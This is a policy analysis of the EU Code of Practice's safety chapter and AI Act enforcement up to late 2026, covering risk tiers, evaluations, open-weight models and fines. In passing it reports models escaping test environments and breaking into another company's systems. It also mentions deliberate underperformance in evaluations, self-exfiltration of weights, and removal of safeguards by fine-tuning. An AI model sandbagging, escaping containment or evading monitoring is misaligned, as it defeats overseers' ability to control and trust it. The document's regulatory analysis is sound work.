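The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is limited to models with systemic risk. It turns the Act's short list of duties for these models into ten commitments. A signatory promises to identify each model's systemic risks, measure them, and release the model only if the risks are acceptable. The signatory itself decides what is acceptable, using criteria it has written down beforehand.

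### The four risks every signatory must assess

The chapter calls these the "specified systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** A model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to develop, acquire or use such weapons, or by making the weapons more destructive.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include goals that conflict with what people intended, deception, self-replication and a model's improvement of itself or other AI systems.
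- **Cyber offence.** A model could enable sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by finding weaknesses in software automatically and writing the code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation.** A model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

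For every risk except loss of control, the definition mentions a "significant" increase in what people can do. A company therefore has to ask how much its model adds to existing tools. A chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook adds very little, but one that helps a beginner solve the practical problems that usually stop beginners could add a lot. Loss of control is different because it does not require a malicious user.

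### How a company identifies further risks

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, starting with a list of ways its model could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The chapter's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power and sexual images of children. The signatory must also consider incidents involving similar models and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel.

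The company then decides which of these risks meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. It also considers whether the harm would be fast, hard to reverse or likely to set off other harms, and whether a few people could cause it.

For example, a company might worry that lonely users will become dependent on its chatbot. With millions of users, the impact could be significant. But less advanced chatbots can have the same effect, so the company could drop the risk on the grounds that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities. That conclusion would be harder to defend if the model's greater skill at long conversations made the dependence worse. The company must explain its reasoning to the AI Office, which can challenge it.

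### From the framework to the release

Suppose a company notifies the Commission on 1 February 2027 that it is training a model called Alder with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It plans to sell access to Alder from 1 September and keep the weights private.

The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how it manages systemic risks. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission (by 1 March) and at least two weeks before the release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the approval.

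For each specified risk, the framework must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company chooses the tiers. For biological risk, it might choose these:

| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps no more than a textbook or web search | Training to refuse dangerous requests |
| 2 | Answers practical laboratory questions as well as a trained biologist | Filters on requests and answers; fuller access for vetted researchers |
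| 3 | Lets untrained people do work that normally requires an expert | No release until the company has stronger safeguards |

The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and say who is responsible for managing risk. A large company can meet this last commitment by having a board committee oversee risk management and an executive monitor it, provided the executive does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for dividing these responsibilities, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

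During training, the company runs quick tests at points it chose in advance, such as after using a certain amount of compute. Before release, it must do a full assessment that estimates the probability and severity of each harm. Its tests can include question sets, red-teaming and "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

The testers have to bring out the model's full abilities. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal can hide an ability. They must be at least as good at getting results from the model as the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios, and they must minimise the chance that the model deliberately performs badly. The chapter describes 20 business days as appropriate for most of these evaluations. It suggests a relevant doctorate or three years' experience as signs that a tester is qualified.

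Suppose Alder scores 52% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the company has set tier 3 to start at 60%. The company must apply a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail, but the chapter does not specify how large. With a margin of five points, Alder is in tier 2 and the company can release it with filters, but with ten, the company must treat it as a tier 3 model and hold it back.

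If a risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or restrict or cancel the release. The safeguards have to withstand deliberate attacks, such as prompts written to get around the model's refusals.

The company also has to protect Alder's weights against theft. At a minimum, its security must be designed to stop a criminal group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The company must prepare for any other attackers it expects, though the chapter does not explicitly require protection against foreign governments. It also has to guard against insiders, including a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company's systems. The listed measures include a register of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption, and a check at least every six months of who and what has access.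 The company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

By 1 September, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies its decision and describes the circumstances in which the justification would no longer hold. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, by 22 September, but it must provide an interim report with the justification without delay.

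The Office does not approve the release, but it will have had the framework since early March, so it can question the tiers long before Alder goes on sale.

### Outside evaluators and "similarly safe" models

The company must also have independent outsiders evaluate Alder for each systemic risk. These evaluators cannot depend on the company financially, and the company must give them adequate time, information and access to the model. It does not have to follow their conclusions, but its report must explain whether and how those conclusions influenced the decision.

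Under one of the two exceptions, the company can go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. WITNESS, a human rights group, regrets in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the stronger requirement it demanded was not included.

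The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose that the company later develops a cheaper model, Alder Light, that is still above the compute threshold. It can use Alder as the reference for biological risk if:

- Alder has been through the full assessment, and the AI Office has its report;
- the company foresees no materially different way in which Alder Light could cause biological harm;
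- Alder Light scores no higher than Alder on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The company can then skip the outside evaluation of biological risk. If Alder Light meets the test for every systemic risk, the company also does not have to update its report every six months or publish a summary. If Alder later stops qualifying as a safe reference model, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

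Models released before 10 July 2025 can also serve as references without going through the Code's process, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. This exemption spared companies from reassessing every old model immediately. The exemption matters less each year, because few new leading models score as low as those of early 2025.

### Monitoring and incident deadlines

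After the release, the company must keep collecting evidence about Alder, for example from users' complaints, online forums and known malware. It must give some independent researchers free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

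If Alder is still one of the company's most capable models, an updated report is due by 1 March 2028. No update is needed if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed or a better model is less than a month away. The company must also review its framework at least once a year.

When a model contributes to a serious incident, or the company has good reason to suspect that it did, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

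| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep the records for at least five years.

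An incident can happen before a model is on sale. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, according to Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Herbosch considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be.

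### What changes when the weights are public

If the company decided to publish Alder's weights, it would have to assess the model again with that in mind. The chapter lists a model's "release and distribution strategies" among the sources of systemic risk, along with how easily attackers can remove its safeguards. It does not forbid open release or set stricter tiers for it. But the safeguards must suit the way the company distributes the model, and many of those that protect a closed model stop working:

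| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Users can switch them off |
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | Users can undo it with a little more training |
| Vetting users or expanding access in stages | Works only until publication |
| Watching for misuse and closing accounts | The developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers |
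| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Still works, unless someone retrains the model on such material |

In an update on safeguards, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which training on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effects of techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that closed models can have this weakness too. Researchers removed safeguards in the same way from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers train further. This is a good reason to test closed models against the same attack, as the Code requires. The two kinds of release still differ in risk, because a closed provider can inspect customers' training data and cut them off.

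Filtering training data is the most promising lasting safeguard. A model that was not trained on detailed material about dangerous biology has less knowledge for an attacker to extract. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of such topics. One method needed less than 1% of the compute used for training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

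The results are mixed, however. Another team found that an attempt at filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Filtering also seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. It may help least with cyber offence, because people need much the same knowledge to find a software weakness whether they want to fix it or exploit it.

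### Why the security duties lapse

A company must protect an open model's weights only until it publishes them. Until then, a leak could make the model public before anyone has finished assessing it.

The chapter also waives the security commitment for a closed model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The waiver is sensible because a criminal would gain little from stealing such a model when a better one is free. It also spares companies the cost of protecting outdated models to the same standard.

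The chapter does not explain how to compare models that are good at different things. A closed model trained on biological data might be worse than a downloadable model at most tasks but better at designing toxins. If the company compared only average scores, it could drop the closed model's protection despite this greater risk. The purpose of the commitment suggests comparing the models separately for each systemic risk.

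The waiver also depends on what other developers do. Anyone who releases a powerful open-weight model, even without assessing it, reduces the security duties of every signatory with a weaker closed model. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. If that gap persists, the commitment will protect most models for no more than about a year.

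### Could an open model pass?

An open model can pass if it is not dangerous without its safeguards. Testers would have to remove its refusals, as an attacker would, and still find its abilities within an acceptable tier. Many useful models could meet this standard. The difficult cases are models that could give substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025, show how hard the judgement can be. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

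Under the Code, the company assesses whether "the systemic risks stemming from the model" are acceptable, but it writes the criteria itself. It could compare gpt-oss only with the alternatives and conclude that releasing it added little danger, because people could already download similar models. It could also ask whether the public should have an almost expert adviser on dangerous biology, and find the same results alarming.

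The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the first approach an assessment of "marginal risk" and warns that small increases can add up. For example, if ten developers each release a model three points better than the last, each can say that its release changed very little, even though the best public model has improved by 30 points. An assessment should therefore also include a fixed limit that does not depend on what other developers have released.

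The relief for similarly safe models is unlikely to help an open model whose only reference model is closed. If the closed model is safe only because of its filters, publishing the open model's weights materially increases the risk, even if the two models have identical scores. An earlier open-weight model would be a better reference, provided the company knew enough about it and it met the other conditions.

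The best attempt so far to fill the gap in the Code comes from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that open models need more conservative thresholds because a company cannot rely on controls after release. They note that nobody has yet set thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Under the Code, a company could respond by using a larger safety margin. For Alder, which scored 52%, a five-point margin might be enough if the model is released behind filters but not if it is released openly.

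Tse and colleagues also give reasons not to treat every risk as worse for open models. They found no substantial evidence that open release increases the risk of losing control. They think misuse of the largest models is mainly a concern with well-resourced attackers, because these models need so much hardware and expertise. Defenders can also run open models on their own machines to look for weaknesses. The Code lets a company consider this benefit, since it lists the balance between attack and defence among the factors that affect risk.

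An open model with modest abilities should pass an honest assessment, and careful filtering of training data might let a stronger one pass on biological risk. A model that is far better at cyberattacks than anything people can already download probably could not pass. The company could offer limited access first, give defenders time to fix the weaknesses the model finds, and publish the weights once the danger has fallen.

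### Should companies set their own limits?

A company that wants to sell a model has a reason to set generous limits on the risk it will accept. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges this but considers it important that companies must choose the limits in advance. Earlier assessments had found that almost no developer defined such limits, so each could decide what was acceptable at release, under commercial pressure. CSET concludes that the chapter goes far beyond industry practice at the time.

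CSET overstates how firmly the Code binds a company. A signatory can revise its framework before a release, as long as it records how and why and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. These requirements let the Office see a convenient change but do not prevent the company from making it.

The companies also have a lot of freedom in how they measure risk. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's dangerous abilities, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Counting them as failures would have made the model appear less dangerous. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, calls OpenAI's approach defensible but points out that it is a choice about which error to prefer.

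How a company combines results from the same tests can matter a great deal. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks into the Code's four specified risks and tested 18 models. The models scored 14 to 37 points lower when the researchers counted the worst results instead of the average. The average is a poor guide to catastrophic risk because an attacker needs only one serious weakness.

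Several critics want more guidance. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) says the Code does not explain how to turn its general requirements into a working system. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the final text has less detail on frameworks than the drafts, perhaps in the hope that companies will agree on common practices. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that differences in methods, baselines and reporting make biological evaluations hard to compare.

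The chairs could hardly have written good numerical limits into the Code in 2025, because there were no settled tests to base them on. A poor test would have given companies an easy target and might soon have become useless. But the AI Office could require common baselines and reporting formats without knowing the right limit for every risk. Martino Lena suggests a public list of the points at which companies make their own judgements, so that the Office can compare their choices. The list would be useful and take little effort, although it would expose bad choices without preventing them.

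Outsiders will see little of this evidence, because the final Code kept the third draft's limit on what signatories must publish and lets them remove commercially sensitive information. The Office is therefore often the only body that can compare what companies report. In a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs asked for regular updates to the chapter, for example every two years. Updates would let the Office replace companies' private methods with shared ones as the tests improve.

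### Do speculative risks crowd out present harms?

In its comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) objected that the list of risks favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over documented harms to fundamental rights. The final list has much the same emphasis. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) observes that the four specified risks are mostly traditional AI safety concerns, and that fundamental rights appear among them only in the definition of manipulation.

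The four risks can no longer all be called theoretical, because OpenAI's models have broken into another company's systems. Rare catastrophes also deserve attention before they happen, because learning from repeated ones would mean unacceptable harm. But this does not justify neglecting harms that people already suffer.

Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) argued in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that under the third draft, DeepSeek, for example, could have signed the Code and ignored bias and disinformation even if the Commission had designated its R1 model as a systemic risk. Under the final text, DeepSeek would have to consider both and explain its conclusions to the AI Office, though it could still decide that neither risk was systemic. This is still an improvement, and Brando Benifei said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code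 of practice* that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights.

The negotiators' *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) argues that a provider should not have this choice. On its reading, the Act uses capabilities to select the models, and the provider of a selected model must then assess all serious risks to health, safety, rights and society. This reading would make particular sense for a model the Commission designated because of its reach. But the Act's definition ties the risks themselves to high-impact capabilities, and the negotiators' stated intent cannot override that wording.

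The chapter offers limited protection against AI-generated sexual images of children. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making them. The harm is already happening, and publishing the weights makes it much harder to stop. But a signatory could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, and many image models are too small for the chapter to apply. Adding the risk to the compulsory list would help with large models, but preventing most of this abuse requires criminal law and rules that also cover smaller models.

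### Does the chapter cost too much?

The costs include expert testers, computing power for the tests, outside evaluators, secure buildings and networks, and staff to write the reports. Large developers were already doing some of this work. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the measures in the Code's third draft with leading companies' voluntary commitments and practices.

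There is no good public estimate of the total compliance cost. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) expressed compliance costs as a share of investment, but it analyzed the Parliament's Article 28b, which had no comparable requirements for outside evaluation or risk tiers.

A rough calculation shows that compliance adds proportionally more to the cost of smaller training runs. At the speed and rental price used earlier for Nvidia's H100 chips, training Alder would cost about $34 million. If compliance required ten people at $200,000 a year each, their pay alone would add $2 million, or about 6%. The same team would add 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run.

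The chapter lets small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, write less detailed reports, give one board member the main responsibility for oversight and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. This reduces their administrative work, but they still have to test for dangerous abilities as rigorously as a large company. That is right, because the harm from a dangerous model does not depend on how many people its developer employs. A company whose model is just above the threshold but well behind the leading models has a better case for relief, and should get it by showing that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk tier.

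## Signatures, enforcement and open-weight models, August 2025 to December 2026

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began, the Commission published the first list of companies that had signed the Code of Practice. According to Kroet (2025), it had 26 names, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had also signed, although both had argued in 2023 that the law should not regulate models.

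Mistral signed the Code a few weeks after joining other European companies in asking for a two-year delay. It had not necessarily changed its mind, because the duties would bind it whether or not it signed, and signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That overstates the pressure, since two large American developers refused all or part of the Code.

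### Who refused, and why

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, which contains the most expensive commitments, and rejected the chapters on documentation and copyright. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes xAI's statement that it "supports AI safety", and the trade publication TechInformed reports that the company accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". xAI still has legal duties on documentation and copyright, and must show the Commission in some other way that it fulfils them.

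Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. It claimed that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, also wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go further on outside evaluation, which it normally requires and the Act leaves open. But by refusing to sign, Meta gave up some legal certainty. Meta was under less time pressure than its competitors because it had released its Llama 3 and Llama 4 models before August 2025 and had two more years to make them comply.

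No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, or on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as it appeared in September 2026. One likely reason is that the Code offers many of them little. The Act already exempts developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold from most of the documentation requirements, and the Code's safety chapter does not apply to them. Only the copyright chapter would help them show compliance.

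The September list had 21 full signatories, down from 28 in April. Eight lesser-known names, such as Accexible and Lawise, were no longer listed, and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Aleph Alpha remained. The total is therefore a poor measure of the Code's reach, which depends on a handful of companies with very large models.

A signature also does not show whether a company has a model in the upper tier. The European Commission's signing rules allow providers without such a model to sign the safety chapter voluntarily if they specify which of their models it will cover.

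### The calendar and the powers

The Act separated the start of the duties from the start of enforcement by a year:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models released from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate those providers and fine them |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 |

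During the first year, the AI Office received notifications and held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the Commission's preferred first tool, and says they will continue and perhaps intensify now that it has formal powers. The Commission may use those powers when talks are not enough.

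*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the Commission's powers by article of the Act. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order a provider to correct a problem (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). In serious cases it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

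The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The €15 million limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, and it can be a much larger share of a start-up's turnover. A company with a turnover of €100 million could have to pay up to 15% of it, while one with €20 billion could have to pay up to 3%, or €600 million. The Commission can set a lower fine.

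According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to supply information. Collecting a fine from a company with no staff or assets in Europe would be harder.

Open weights make evaluations easier, because the AI Office can download the model, test it without asking the developer for access, and remove its refusals as an attacker would. They make recalls nearly useless. Fines still work on developers with European business to lose, such as Mistral, but may not work on a Chinese laboratory that only publishes weights.

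The Commission also set up a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a channel through which companies that build on a model can report its provider, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The channel for companies could help with open-weight models in particular, because downstream companies often know more than the developer about how a published model behaves in use.

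The scientific panel, which can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model below the compute threshold, now has 60 members. It had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026, so the Act's main safeguard against efficient models below the threshold was not working for most of the first year.

### What the AI omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act a week before the powers took effect. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, is usually called the AI omnibus and entered into force on 27 July 2026.

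The law mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for uses such as recruitment and education will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the law did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. It also left the Commission's August 2026 powers unchanged.

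In a 2023 non-paper, France, Germany and Italy called for regulating applications by law and leaving models to self-regulation. By late 2026 nearly the reverse had happened. The rules for models were in force and enforceable with fines, while developers of most high-risk applications had at least another year to prepare.

The omnibus changed who supervises some products built on general-purpose models. According to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. It is also responsible for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model. The Dutch authorities would normally supervise a similar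 tool that a Dutch company built on one of Mistral's models.

The change makes sense for companies that control the whole chain from model to product. It does much less for open-weight models, because people mostly use them in products built by someone other than the developer. National authorities supervise those products, and many governments were slow to set them up. Only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point by March 2026, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service cited in the Yicai article. The deadline was August 2025.

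From 2 December 2026, the omnibus also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of anyone without their consent. Unlike the Code's safety chapter, the ban applies regardless of model size, and it also covers open-source systems. It cannot stop someone from running a modified model in private, which is a matter for the police.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complicated than the title suggests. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative until then, and took the requests as a sign that it now expected providers to have prepared.

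Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described some of these to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how developers protect their models, digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI;
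- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had been in close contact with some for months.

These questions mainly concern companies that keep their weights private. The question about outside evaluators matters more for open-weight developers, who cannot withdraw a model after release.

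The Commission sent a second set of requests, about copyright, to more than 30 companies. It chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Open-source developers have these duties too, so this was the part of the first enforcement round most likely to affect ordinary open models. Euractiv had earlier reported that many developers supplied only sketchy summaries or none.

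If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company if it still fails to answer.

### Is the AI Office too small or too slow?

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, cited slightly different figures from a Commission official, who counted 145 people in the whole Office, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected it to cover 5 to 15 providers. With 15 providers, a team of 36 would have fewer than two and a half people for each, and each provider may have several models.

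The Commission proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. In August the Office also began recruiting 40 contract staff, including technology specialists and lawyers. Forkast reported that this would bring the total to about 165. Many of them will need to understand models that companies' own researchers test for much higher pay.

SaferAI was one of the organisations that had urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate its few staff on the developers of the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Concentrating on these developers is a sensible use of a small staff, but it would leave most open-weight developers with little supervision unless their models were among the most capable.

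In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, which gave critics of a cautious approach their strongest example. Brando Benifei, who had negotiated the Act for the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to be more active. OpenAI did notify the Office, so the reporting duty did not fail completely, but it is fair to ask whether the Office hears of such events early enough to act.

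The criticism of the AI Office's pace is only partly fair. Before August 2026 the Office could not compel anyone to answer, and it sent its first formal requests 22 days after gaining that power. The year of dialogue is harder to judge because its results are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the Office persuaded companies to fix serious problems or accepted weak explanations.

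American pressure could make the Commission more cautious. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Most providers of the leading closed models are American, so any large fine under the AI Act would probably provoke a similar reaction.

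### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had reached outside systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

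The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and in October lawyers questioned whether the Commission could act over incidents in tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

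The exemption would not help a company that ran the test when its model was already on sale. For unreleased models, the Commission says in its guidelines that the duties for systemic-risk models apply from the start of the main training run. That reading fits the purpose of those duties, which is partly to make providers assess risks before release. But the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, and the exemption is broadly worded.

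Whether the Act applies before release matters even more for open-weight developers than for OpenAI and Anthropic. If it applied only after release, a regulator could still order the provider of a closed model to add filters or suspend access. But the most effective remedies for an open-weight model would no longer be available by the time the regulator had authority to act.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

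When negotiators agreed on the exemption in December 2023, the best-known European open-weight model was Mistral 7B, far too small to be among the most capable models. They could expect the compute threshold to separate most open models from the dangerous ones, but that separation has become much less certain.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. CEPS expected open-source models to match cyber capabilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos after about six months.

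Six months is enough time to fix many known software flaws if the developer of the closed model shares what it finds, but it is little time for a hospital or water company that updates its systems once a year. Filters and restricted access on closed models therefore give defenders time, and the law has to address what happens when an open model catches up.

### Do the leading open-weight models exceed the threshold?

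Developers' published figures allow rough estimates for several models, using the formula of six operations per active parameter per training token:

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Qwen3-235B, from Alibaba | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
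| Kimi K2, from Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |

All three were among the best open-weight models of their time, and all fall below 10^25 FLOP. The estimates leave out later reinforcement learning and any private synthetic data, which count towards the legal total. To reach the threshold, those would have had to double the compute for Qwen3 and triple it for the other two, so the law probably did not presume that any of them posed a systemic risk. Their developers also released them before August 2025, so even the ordinary duties do not apply until August 2027.

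These figures do not show whether the models of late 2026 exceed the threshold, and Moonshot's newest models could plausibly be on either side of it. If Moonshot's training compute has grown fourfold a year since Kimi K2, the rate that an earlier study estimated for leading models, it would now be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. But American export controls on chips may have slowed this growth, and more efficient training could have let Moonshot reach the same ability with less compute.

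Mistral's models are closer to the systemic-risk threshold than its 2023 arguments suggested. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, is above it. The open-source exemption would not have covered the model even below the threshold, because Mistral published the weights under a licence that forbids commercial use without a separate agreement. Since the model was released before August 2025, Mistral has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

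Mistral Large 3 was released in December 2025, after the duties began, under an Apache 2.0 licence, which meets the Act's conditions. About 41 billion of its parameters are active for each token, so Mistral would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Mistral said it trained the model on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. At the practical speed the Commission assumes for the similar H100, those chips would take about 79 days to reach that total. A run of that length is quite possible for a company's largest model.

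The open-source exemption applies to Mistral Large 3 only if the model is below the training-compute threshold. Otherwise, Mistral has all the duties the Act places on providers of general-purpose models. A few weeks of extra training could be enough to cross the threshold without visibly changing what the model can do.

Outsiders cannot tell from their own estimates whether a provider has notified the Commission or argued that its model is an exception. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other organisations pointed out a related weakness, that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Inspectors would need records of chip use to check compute, but they could check an open-weight model's test results by repeating the tests.

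### Does the 2023 bargain still hold?

The compromise depended on the assumptions that models below the threshold were not among the most capable, and that releasing less capable models under an open licence did little harm. DeepSeek-V3 had already weakened the first assumption by the end of 2024. An open-weight model six months behind the leading closed models would weaken the second, because it could probably do most of what they could do six months earlier.

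The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which makes this harder to correct. An open-weight model that stays a few months behind them might never meet the definition, even after it passes capability levels at which closed models had to undergo full assessments. The Act would presume that it has high-impact capabilities only if its training used enough compute.

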